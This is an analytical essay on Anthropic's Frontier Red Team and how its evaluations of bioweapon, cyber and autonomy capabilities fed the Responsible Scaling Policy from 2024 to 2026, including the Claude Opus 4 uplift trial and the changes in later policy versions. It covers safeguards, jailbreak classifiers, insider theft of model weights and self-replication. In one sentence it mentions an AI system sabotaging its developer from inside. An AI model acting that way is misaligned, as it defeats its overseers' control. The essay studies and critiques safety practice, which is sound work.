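# Robert Heaton on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and its part in the Responsible Scaling Policy and public policy

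## What Heaton said about the team in February 2025

Robert Heaton is a programmer and blogger who works as a researcher on the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He previously worked as a software engineer at the payments company Stripe, where he took part in the database migration he described in *Migrating bajillions of database records at Stripe* (2015).

The Frontier Red Team tests whether AI models have dangerous abilities, mainly in biology, cybersecurity and autonomy (the ability to carry out long tasks without help). The name comes from security work, where a red team attacks its own side's defences to find weaknesses. Anthropic uses the team's test results to apply its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's self-imposed rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models. The team also deals with governments.

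Heaton has written little publicly about the team. He published a recruiting post, *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, on 3 February 2025, and he gives his job in one line of *About me*, the profile page of the same website. He seems to have published nothing about the team since. The later posts on his home page are about hobby projects, the newest of which (June 2025) is a small programming language for children's dice games. Heaton calls the job the best and weirdest he has ever had, but he was trying to attract applicants and had good reason to pick out the parts that engineers would like. Still, he lists the team's duties in enough detail to compare them with the policy they serve.

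### The policy the team tests for

Heaton wrote while version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was in force. It took effect on 15 October 2024 and replaced a first version from September 2023. Its central commitment was that Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most of the document is about how the company would work out which safeguards a model needs.

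An AI Safety Level, or ASL, is a numbered set of those safeguards. In the first version, the label also applied to models. Each level has deployment safeguards against misuse by people with access to the model, and security safeguards against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. When Heaton wrote, Anthropic's models were all at ASL-2. At that level, Anthropic trains a model to refuse harmful requests, publishes a report on it, and keeps security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is much stricter. The defences have to hold against people who keep trying to misuse the model, and the weights have to be safe from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own staff, though not from a state programme that specifically targets Anthropic. The company first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, three months after Heaton's post.

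A capability threshold is a level of ability, which Anthropic sets in advance, at which the current safeguards are no longer enough. Version 2.0 of the policy had two, one of which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed that threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The comparison was with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year but no special expertise at the start. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

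The other threshold concerned AI research itself. A model crosses it if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it dramatically accelerates progress. The company estimated that "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as though they were extra computing power, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It got this figure by multiplying yearly growth of 4.2 times in raw training compute, 2.8 times in algorithmic efficiency and 3 times from improvements made after training, the last of these an informal guess. It set the threshold for dramatic acceleration at two such years of growth in one, which is 35², or roughly a thousandfold.

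Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks. It listed them among the abilities it would keep assessing, acknowledged that defenders might use the same skills, and promised to run tests before or after release.

Anthropic starts with a quick check of where a model stands relative to the thresholds. It then tests the model fully if the model has at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and technique have accumulated. Full testing requires the company to map the most likely routes to catastrophic harm and run evaluations that give strong evidence that the model lacks the skills for them. The company must also show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not elicit those skills, and informally forecast how much the scores will rise before the next round. If Anthropic cannot make the case that a model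 is well short of a threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it.

An evaluation in this sense tests what a model can do when testers try to draw out its abilities, which researchers call elicitation, rather than what it usually does. A thief who stole the model's weights could remove the training that makes it refuse requests, so the testers use versions without that training. They also supply the tools, expert prompts and extra training that a realistic attacker could obtain.

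Elicitation is also the method's weak point. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published five months before version 2.0, Anthropic admitted that no testing process can guarantee to draw out everything a model can do. There is also no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability and training the model to have it. A reassuring result is therefore only as good as the effort behind it, so a lot depends on the people who build the tests, the same people Heaton wanted to hire.

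### The work Heaton described

Heaton says the team's mission is to find out whether AI models have "critical, advanced capabilities" and to help the world prepare. The second part is more surprising, because a company could test its models and adjust its safeguards without helping anyone else prepare.

Heaton first asks whether models can design bioweapons or speed up vaccine research, and whether they can run massive cyberattacks or defend critical infrastructure. He then asks about self-improvement, building a business and flying drones. Where models can't yet do these things, he adds, the team wants to know when they might.

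The pairing is fair as a description of research, since the same skill in biology could help make weapons or vaccines, but the policy gives more weight to the danger. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defence to keep pace with attack, and a model that crosses it needs ASL-3 safeguards however good it is at vaccines. Cyber was the only area where the company left open whether defensive uses could make stronger safeguards unnecessary.

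The looser questions are more relevant to the policy than they seem. One of the dangers in version 2.0 is a model that earns its own revenue and spends it on running copies of itself in operations that are hard to shut down, so it matters whether a model can build a business. (In June 2025 Anthropic described on the team's research blog how it had let Claude run an automated shop in its office for about a month.) Heaton also jokes that engineers on the team spend half their time wondering how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a model would need to build a computer cluster to copy itself onto. The first RSP had treated that kind of self-replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 demoted it to a checkpoint, defined as the ability to do, unaided, a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic no longer believed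 that replication skills at the level it had first considered called for ASL-3. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its preparations, but would not automatically move it up a level.

Heaton writes that the team is part of both the policy and the research organisations at Anthropic, and that it works with top experts in each of its fields and with "key national security and policy actors". He links to a Wall Street Journal profile of the team by Sam Schechner, published in December 2024. According to a summary of the profile in the newsletter Ben's Bites, the team had grown to 11 people under Logan Graham, a former adviser to the British prime minister. Schechner wrote in his summary line that it is largely up to companies to determine whether their AI is capable of superhuman harm. Two months after the profile, Heaton linked to seven job listings,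 which is a lot for a team of 11, though some were for the same role in different cities.

The first kind of job was for engineers, who build and run the RSP evaluations. They design tests with specialists inside and outside the company. They build software for interpreting the results, as well as sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments where a model can attempt something dangerous without touching real systems. They also handle elicitation by building "agentic frameworks", the tools and instructions that let a model work through a long task, to "squeeze the best possible performance" out of it.

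What Anthropic wrote in May 2024 helps explain why this needs so much engineering. Question-and-answer tests are quick to run but can be poor guides to real-world risk. Trials that compare people using a model with people using a search engine are more informative but slow. For autonomy, the informative tests give a model tasks in a realistic virtual environment, and these are among the most laborious to build. Staff have to isolate vulnerable machines, block harmful outputs and, when a task involves the open internet, manually review how the model uses its tools.

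The second kind of job was for researchers in small sub-teams for autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. (MATS, a research training programme, lists Newton Cheng as the cyber lead.) They start earlier in the process, by working out what would make a model dangerous in their field, how it could cause catastrophic harm and what abilities it would need. Then they design tests, run large experiments on current models and try to predict when models will gain the abilities they lack. In biology, for instance, a researcher might begin with the person described in the policy's threshold, a science graduate with money and a year to spend, and ask at which step that person would most likely fail. Testing how much the model helps at that step is much more useful than testing it on textbook facts that the graduate could look up.

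Together, the two groups cover everything that version 2.0 requires for a full round of testing, including forecasts. The researchers also do something outside that procedure: they build safe demonstrations of dangerous capabilities to show to "experts and stakeholders". This is the most concrete thing in the post about helping the world to prepare, but Heaton gives no example and names nobody who had seen one. A successful demonstration shows that a model can do something, whereas an evaluation also counts the failures.

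### Who decides and who checks

Heaton describes the team's tests but does not say who decides whether to release a model, what test result would prevent a release, or who checks the team's work.

Anthropic went a little further in its advertisement for the evaluation engineers, *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*. According to the version online in August 2025, past projects included environments that could run thousands of tests at once and an analysis system that cut evaluation time from days to minutes. Applicants needed neither a background in AI research nor expertise in any of the risk areas. Their duties would include contributing to capability reports that "directly inform model release decisions". But in its list of the role's attractions, Anthropic told applicants, "Your code determines whether models with unprecedented capabilities get released."

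The first claim fits the policy, but the second overstates it. Under version 2.0, a Capability Report contains the test results, an argument that the model is far enough from each threshold, and a recommendation about release. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for seeing that the company carries out the policy, and they make the decision. If they decide to release, the procedure has them "share" the decision and the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, but it includes no vote at this step.

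Heaton could not have named a score that would stop a release, because the policy no longer contained one. In May 2024 Anthropic had still favoured fixing the alarming results in advance, arguing that clear commitments help to keep production pressure from loosening the standard. Version 2.0 replaced fixed tests with the written case. Anthropic's reasons were that predefined tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) calls the new approach "more flexible and nuanced". It is more flexible, because a written case can take in evidence that a single score would miss. But the people writing it also have more room to argue their way to the answer the company would like, which is the danger Anthropic had pointed to in May.

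Anthropic could still release a model that crossed a threshold once ASL-3 was in place and further tests had confirmed that the model did not need ASL-4. If ASL-3 wasn't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if those measures fell short, which it expected to be rare. If a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, while admitting the overall risk and pressing the US government to act.

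The closest thing to a check on the team was Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing group, which takes an adversarial view of the company's evaluations as a "second line of defense". In his talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the group's leader, Evan Hubinger, tied its work to the internal review that version 2.0 of the policy requires. The group had already raised the possibility that testers had not drawn out the full capabilities of Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, and its comments went to the board and, in summary, to the US Department of Commerce. This gave the check some substance, but the reviewers were colleagues of the team, and in May 2024 Anthropic also named them among the teams building the evaluations.

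Outsiders had fewer ways to check Anthropic's work. Anthropic promised to seek expert input while it developed and ran its assessments, but said only that it "may" do so before a final decision. It would notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2. About once a year, it would commission a third party to review whether it had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a Capability Report and sent it to the right people, but would not be asked to judge whether the tests in it were good enough.

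## From test results to a safety level in 2025

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 using the procedure for which Heaton's team provides evidence. The two Sonnet models stayed at ASL-2. Claude Opus 4 became the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3, although the company had not established that it crossed the threshold.

### How a result became a decision

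Anthropic revised the policy on 31 March and again on 14 May, but kept the order of the steps. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still placed the burden of proof on whoever wanted the lower safety level. If testers could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, the higher level applied, even if they had not shown that the model was dangerous.

The Frontier Red Team tested the model and wrote the Capability Report, which the Alignment Stress Testing team then criticised. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two Claude 4 models, the testers generally repeated each test on several snapshots, copies of a model saved at different points in training. Some snapshots did better in biology and others in cyber or autonomy, so the report included the scores from all of them. This was cautious, because decision-makers would see a worrying score from any snapshot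 even if the released model did not repeat it.

The report and the criticism went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision. Normally they would collect feedback on their conclusions afterwards, to improve the next round. For "high-stakes issues", Anthropic said only that they would "likely" ask for feedback before deciding. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

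If the case failed, staff had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that the ASL-3 protections were in place and adequate, and the same two people would judge it. Follow-up tests had to rule out ASL-4, and in March Anthropic had added a higher weapons threshold for them. A model would cross it by substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme. Until ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic also could not train another model as capable as the one that needed it, and would have to pause any training run that reached that level.

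Most of the team's tests were what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations. If a model does badly on one, the team can be confident that it lacks the ability being tested, but a good score means only that the team can't rule the ability out with that test. To show that a model has crossed a threshold, the team needs a rule-in evaluation, which is harder to run and usually involves human volunteers. With this mix of tests, it is much easier to conclude that a model might have crossed a threshold than that it has.

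### Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays at ASL-2

Six weeks after Heaton's post, Anthropic published *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), which covered a year of work and four model releases. The company concluded that the models showed "early warning" signs but fell short of the thresholds for substantially higher risk to national security.

Claude's scores on cyber tests had risen fast. Cybench is a public set of challenges in which the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of them within five attempts, while Anthropic's best model a year earlier had solved about five percent. On an easier set, written for high-school competitions, Claude had gone from solving under a quarter of the challenges to nearly all of them in less than a year. The team also wrote its own challenges to make sure the model had not simply seen the answers in training.

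In a more realistic test, the team worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to build simulated networks of about 50 machines. No model could carry out an attack on these networks unaided, but Claude and other models replicated an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency when the researchers gave them Incalmo, a purpose-built set of software tools. The models' measured ability therefore depended on the tools they were given, which is the elicitation problem again. Anthropic expected later models to need less of this help. None of these results could have moved Claude to ASL-3, because the policy had no cyber threshold.

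Within a year, Claude had gone from scoring below world-class virologists to scoring comfortably above them on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The team also ran small trials in which Anthropic employees and outside participants planned a bioweapons scenario on paper. Groups with Claude seemed to do better than groups with only the internet, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality. Outside experts who put questions to Claude reached mixed conclusions.

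It may seem odd that a model could beat virologists and still be below a threshold defined by what a science graduate could do. The threshold is about completing a long chain of difficult steps, though, and the virology test covers only part of that chain. The team concluded that Claude could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps, but that Anthropic's models were getting closer to the ASL-3 threshold. (The American and British government testing institutes had also examined the model before release, and Anthropic drew on their analysis.)

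### Claude Opus 4 and the result that was too close

By May, Anthropic could no longer make the same case for its most capable model. The key evidence was a longer write-up of the same kind of trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculates "uplift" by dividing the assisted score by the control score.

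| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more is significant added risk | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | At or above expert level on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

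Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 in the trial was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out ASL-3. The arithmetic supports that judgment. The control group averaged 25%, so an uplift of 2.8 would have required an assisted score of 70%, only seven points above the actual 63%. Each average had a margin of error of 13 points. The control group's margin matters most because its score is the denominator. If the true control average were 12%, an assisted score of 63% would be an uplift of more than 5, and if it were 38%, the uplift would be about 1.7.

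No model could have reached the upper line of 5 in this trial, because even a group that wrote perfect plans would have scored only four times the control average. Anthropic gave an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but that was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two averages. With a control group this good, the trial could hardly have shown that a model gave dangerous uplift, though it could help to show that one did not.

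The other results were mixed. On the first of two long virology tasks, which an AI agent works through from start to finish, Claude Opus 4 scored above the threshold for ruling a model in. Anthropic wrote that the model's performance on the two tasks increased concern, but did not treat it as decisive. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk in certain parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. All the participants in the uplift trial made critical errors too. On the knowledge questions, Claude Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

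Anthropic therefore concluded only that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold. It did rule out the need for ASL-4. It called the ASL-3 decision precautionary and provisional, and left open a return to ASL-2 if further testing cleared the model. In its announcement, Anthropic explained that the policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But its own rules required ASL-3 once it could not show that the model was safely below the threshold, so the decision was less voluntary than this explanation suggests.

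According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already voluntarily decided, after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to give its next top model the stronger protections even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to practice running them. So the trend in the earlier results influenced the move to ASL-3 as much as the scores in the table did.

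### What the comparison group adds

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain that red-team reports rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with conventional tools. Without one, readers can't tell whether a frightening answer from a model is more useful than a web search. This criticism applies to the Deloitte interviews, in which specialists judged the model's answers and nobody attempted the same work without it. The uplift trial included a control group to provide this baseline.

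The paper's criticisms of uplift trials themselves are harder to answer. Vaccaro and colleagues fault existing studies, including Anthropic's, for inadequate samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. They want enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Groups of eight to ten, with margins as wide as these, look small by that standard. They also want a third condition in which the AI does the task alone. Without it, nobody can tell from the trial Anthropic described whether participants contributed anything or just handed in Claude's work, which would affect how much skill an attacker needs.

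On the other hand, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the same ratio that Anthropic uses because it allows comparisons between tasks, and they suggest an uplift of 5 as an example of a worrying effect. But the ratio's maximum depends on how well the control group does, so a fixed threshold of 5 can be easy to reach in one trial and impossible in another. Adding participants would narrow the margins of error but wouldn't fix this.

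### "Faster, not slower"

In the March post, Anthropic claimed that the team's work "helps us move faster, not slower". It argued that by planning its evaluations in advance and committing to thresholds that would call for more security, it can advance the frontier rapidly and be confident that it is acting responsibly. A company without such a plan might discover a dangerous ability just before a launch and have to choose between a long delay and an unsafe release.

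Claude Opus 4 is a good example of this working. Anthropic took the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a warning and began to prepare. It trained classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful biological information. It also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which would slow the theft of such a large file. By the time the tests failed to clear Claude Opus 4, these protections were ready, so Anthropic could release it.

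But this shows only that early testing helps a company schedule its safeguards, not that a bad result would stop the company. The results for Claude Opus 4 changed the conditions of its release, and those conditions were burdensome. The classifiers use extra computing power and block some legitimate requests, and 5.2% of Anthropic's employees were working on security or related jobs. It would be stronger evidence of restraint if Anthropic held back a model or paused a training run because the safeguards were not ready. The policy provided for both, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the 2026 version dropped the pause commitment.

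On the 2025 evidence, evaluations served more to set conditions on a model's release than to prevent it. This can still make a model safer, provided the company can't loosen the conditions when they become inconvenient.

### Changing the conditions

Anthropic loosened the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, the same month it first activated ASL-3. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" by name. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defined sophistication by access, not skill, so the term applied to anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered employees, but only those without such access.

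Anthropic argued that these people mattered little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. Its weapons scenarios involve large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model, which it considered more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably gets past the safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. For automated AI research, Anthropic was more worried about an AI system sabotaging the company from inside. In its update log, Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" to a footnote.

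The argument is reasonable up to a point, but a single employee who copied and published the weights could give large numbers of people an unguarded model that they wouldn't need to jailbreak. In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic warned that stolen weights would allow the persistent, unfettered access that its weapons scenarios depend on. It did have some protection against its own staff, since anyone who wanted access to the weights needed a second person's approval. This makes the change less alarming in practice, but it also makes it less clear why Anthropic needed to take these employees out of the standard just before having to meet it.

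On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, also pointed out that the 2023 policy had committed the company to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and that it had now reached ASL-3 without doing so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated", that Anthropic had changed how the levels worked in October 2024, and that any revision needed the board's approval. The company later added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching ASL-4.

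"Quietly" is only partly fair, because Anthropic recorded the change and its reason in the changelog of the March version. It said that dangerous abilities don't come neatly grouped into levels, so it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But the entry on its website described that version as "minor updates" and mentioned only the new commitment, not the one it replaced. The old promise would also have mattered for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-4 using a scenario it called preliminary and had not yet published what ASL-4 safeguards would involve.

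Outsiders could compare two versions of the policy, but they had much less chance of noticing if Anthropic broke the one in force. When Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It judged the risk minimal in every case. The elicitation lapse is more serious because it could make a model look safer than it is, and outsiders learned of it because Anthropic chose to tell them.

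### A top mark of 34%

At the end of the year, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Despite these complaints, Anthropic came first in their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, with 34% on 65 weighted criteria. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so Anthropic could have done much better by adopting practices other companies already had.

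These scores rate companies' written commitments, not how well the companies test their models or whether they keep those commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is also severe for a field this young. Anthropic had explained in the policy's changelog that its commitments were vague because the science of evaluation was not yet mature enough to say exactly how much of a safety margin a model needed.

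Still, one of the paper's main findings applies well to the Claude Opus 4 decision. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "acceptable" without saying how to measure it. Anthropic did put a number on "acceptable" in its uplift trial, but in the system card rather than the policy, and then set the number aside because the result was too close to it. Its discretion led to stronger safeguards this time, but someone who had read only the policy could not have predicted that, and would have had no grounds to object if Anthropic had accepted 2.53 as a pass.

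Anthropic scored 75% on the criterion of having a dedicated executive responsible for risk, its Responsible Scaling Officer, while the median company scored zero. In other industries, a risk officer helps to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. At Anthropic, the same officer also approved releases, resolved ambiguities in the policy, and received staff reports that the company had broken it.

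## The 2026 policy and its outside reviewers

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy under which it had released Claude Opus 4. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the old pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The company now commits to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, setting public safety goals and working towards outside review. Its promise to hold models back applies only in certain competitive situations.

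### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on every company that builds advanced AI. If the careful companies paused development to add safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

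The policy therefore has two lists of measures for each dangerous ability. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the second is what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic won't commit to carrying out the second list on its own.

The lists differ most for AI that can automate research. Under the industry list, a developer should argue convincingly that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal the model to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic's own list includes funding ambitious security research, logging all its critical development work, searching the logs for threats, and examining its models for dangerous tendencies. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make that argument.

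The 2026 policy uses AI Safety Levels only as names for protections that Anthropic already has. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. It now sets its goals for improvement in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic publicly grades itself on these goals but says they are not hard commitments. It will "strive to avoid" lowering goals just because it has failed to reach them.

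The other new document is the Risk Report, due every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must describe the main dangers, its test results and its protections, and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. It must also report any notable departure from the protections it described last time.

Anthropic promises to delay only "highly capable" models, those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in sensitive fields. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. So Anthropic has not promised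 to delay in a close race with careless rivals, which is when it would be under the most pressure to compromise on safety.

### Where a test result goes now

Under version 2.2, a test result that failed to clear a model led to stronger safeguards. Under version 3.0, test results are evidence in a Risk Report. "Internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and write the report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.4, which followed in July, names the Frontier Red Team, so an outsider can't learn from the policy who runs the tests. The rule requiring a full round of testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute is also gone.

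Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each model, but when it releases one significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it has to publish an analysis of the new risks, in the system card or elsewhere.

Results on biological and chemical weapons can still have firm consequences. Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make such weapons, regardless of what competitors do. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also now approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

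Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish what they like except confidential information. But the board receives the report only after the executives have approved it, and the reviewers receive it within a week of the board and then have 30 days to comment. A bad review could embarrass Anthropic and change its next decision, but would usually come too late to change the current one. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report.

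### Four amendments in five months

Anthropic amended the policy twice in April and again in May and July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and differs from the February version in several important ways.

| Provision | Version 3.0, February | Version 3.4, July |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research threshold | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
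| Novel weapons threshold | Significant help towards weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | The model can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, for weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic, after consulting the board and the Trust | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval |
| Outside review on request | No provision | The Trust can demand it |
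| Staff who see the unredacted report | All with regular clearance | At least 200 |
| Pausing in other situations | Not mentioned | Anthropic would "strongly consider" it |

The Trust's new powers are an improvement because Anthropic can no longer choose its reviewers alone. The change in the last row is smaller because, as Anthropic explains in its update log, it was always free to pause, and the new wording doesn't require it to.

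The weapons threshold became harder to meet in one way and easier in another. A model now has to replace scarce expertise instead of just helping a team significantly, but the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it had in mind.

Anthropic rewrote the automated research threshold in April and again in July. In July it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors hold the overall pace steady or slow it. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate, and a steady overall pace isn't good evidence of that. Testers have to judge how close a model is to this threshold, which Anthropic admits has "proven difficult to operationalize".

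### How much a finding still binds the company

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on for important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He thinks the whole arrangement depends on trust, because Anthropic can change the contents whenever it likes and is itself the judge of whether it has met the standard of a "strong argument". He expects Anthropic mostly to do what it thinks is right, and sees little in the document that would make it do anything else.

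The research institute GovAI is more sympathetic. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It values the Risk Reports and the Roadmap for their transparency, though both still rely largely on the company's own account. It also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

The 2026 policy makes a big change to what happens by default after a bad test result. Under the old pledge, Anthropic could not go ahead with a model that lacked adequate safeguards unless it invoked an exception for competition from less careful rivals. Now it can go ahead unless one of the two competitive situations applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one does.

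Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that critics should look at what the company does. Mowshowitz reproduced his reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed Anthropic's failings. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. In the meantime it offered them to a limited group of partners for defensive work. He estimated that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by waiting.

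If his account is right, Anthropic held back a model to its own disadvantage, which it had not done in the 2025 cases. But the policy has no threshold for cyber abilities, so it didn't require the delay. The example is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes act on a dangerous capability, but weak evidence that the RSP makes them do it.

Calvin also accused Anthropic of being the first company to supplement its safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework". He said the framework had no binding provisions on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

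The RSP partly explains why there are two documents. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and addresses legal requirements, such as those in California's SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks. The RSP covers internal models. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that one poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. This rule doesn't require it to stop using the model. If Calvin is right about the framework, the disclosure requirement appears only in the voluntary RSP.

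### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 staff

The first Risk Report, in February 2026, covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. That model had reached the ceiling on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so they could no longer rule anything out. Anthropic therefore based its judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low.

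METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report with access to some unpublished material. In its 8 May review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it was small, its answer options were too coarse and its questions were badly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

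The mistake affected one answer out of 16, about 6% of the sample, and made the model look safer. The sample is also too small to establish much about staff opinion. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had answered "no", up to 17% of a large staff could still have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A bigger survey would fix that, but the threshold concerns what the model can do, and polling staff is a poor way to find out. One researcher who had got the model to do a colleague's job would be more informative than 15 who had never managed it. The elicitation problem recurs here because a survey mostly captures what staff have noticed while using the model for their own work.

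METR's further objection, which later became important, was that Anthropic's argument focused on full automation and missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it replaced the researchers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the Risk Report. But METR's own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. The second point is fairly weak, since an AI company might not announce that its research had become automated. Both pieces of evidence also came after the model's release. Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer, but its published case was not enough to support it.

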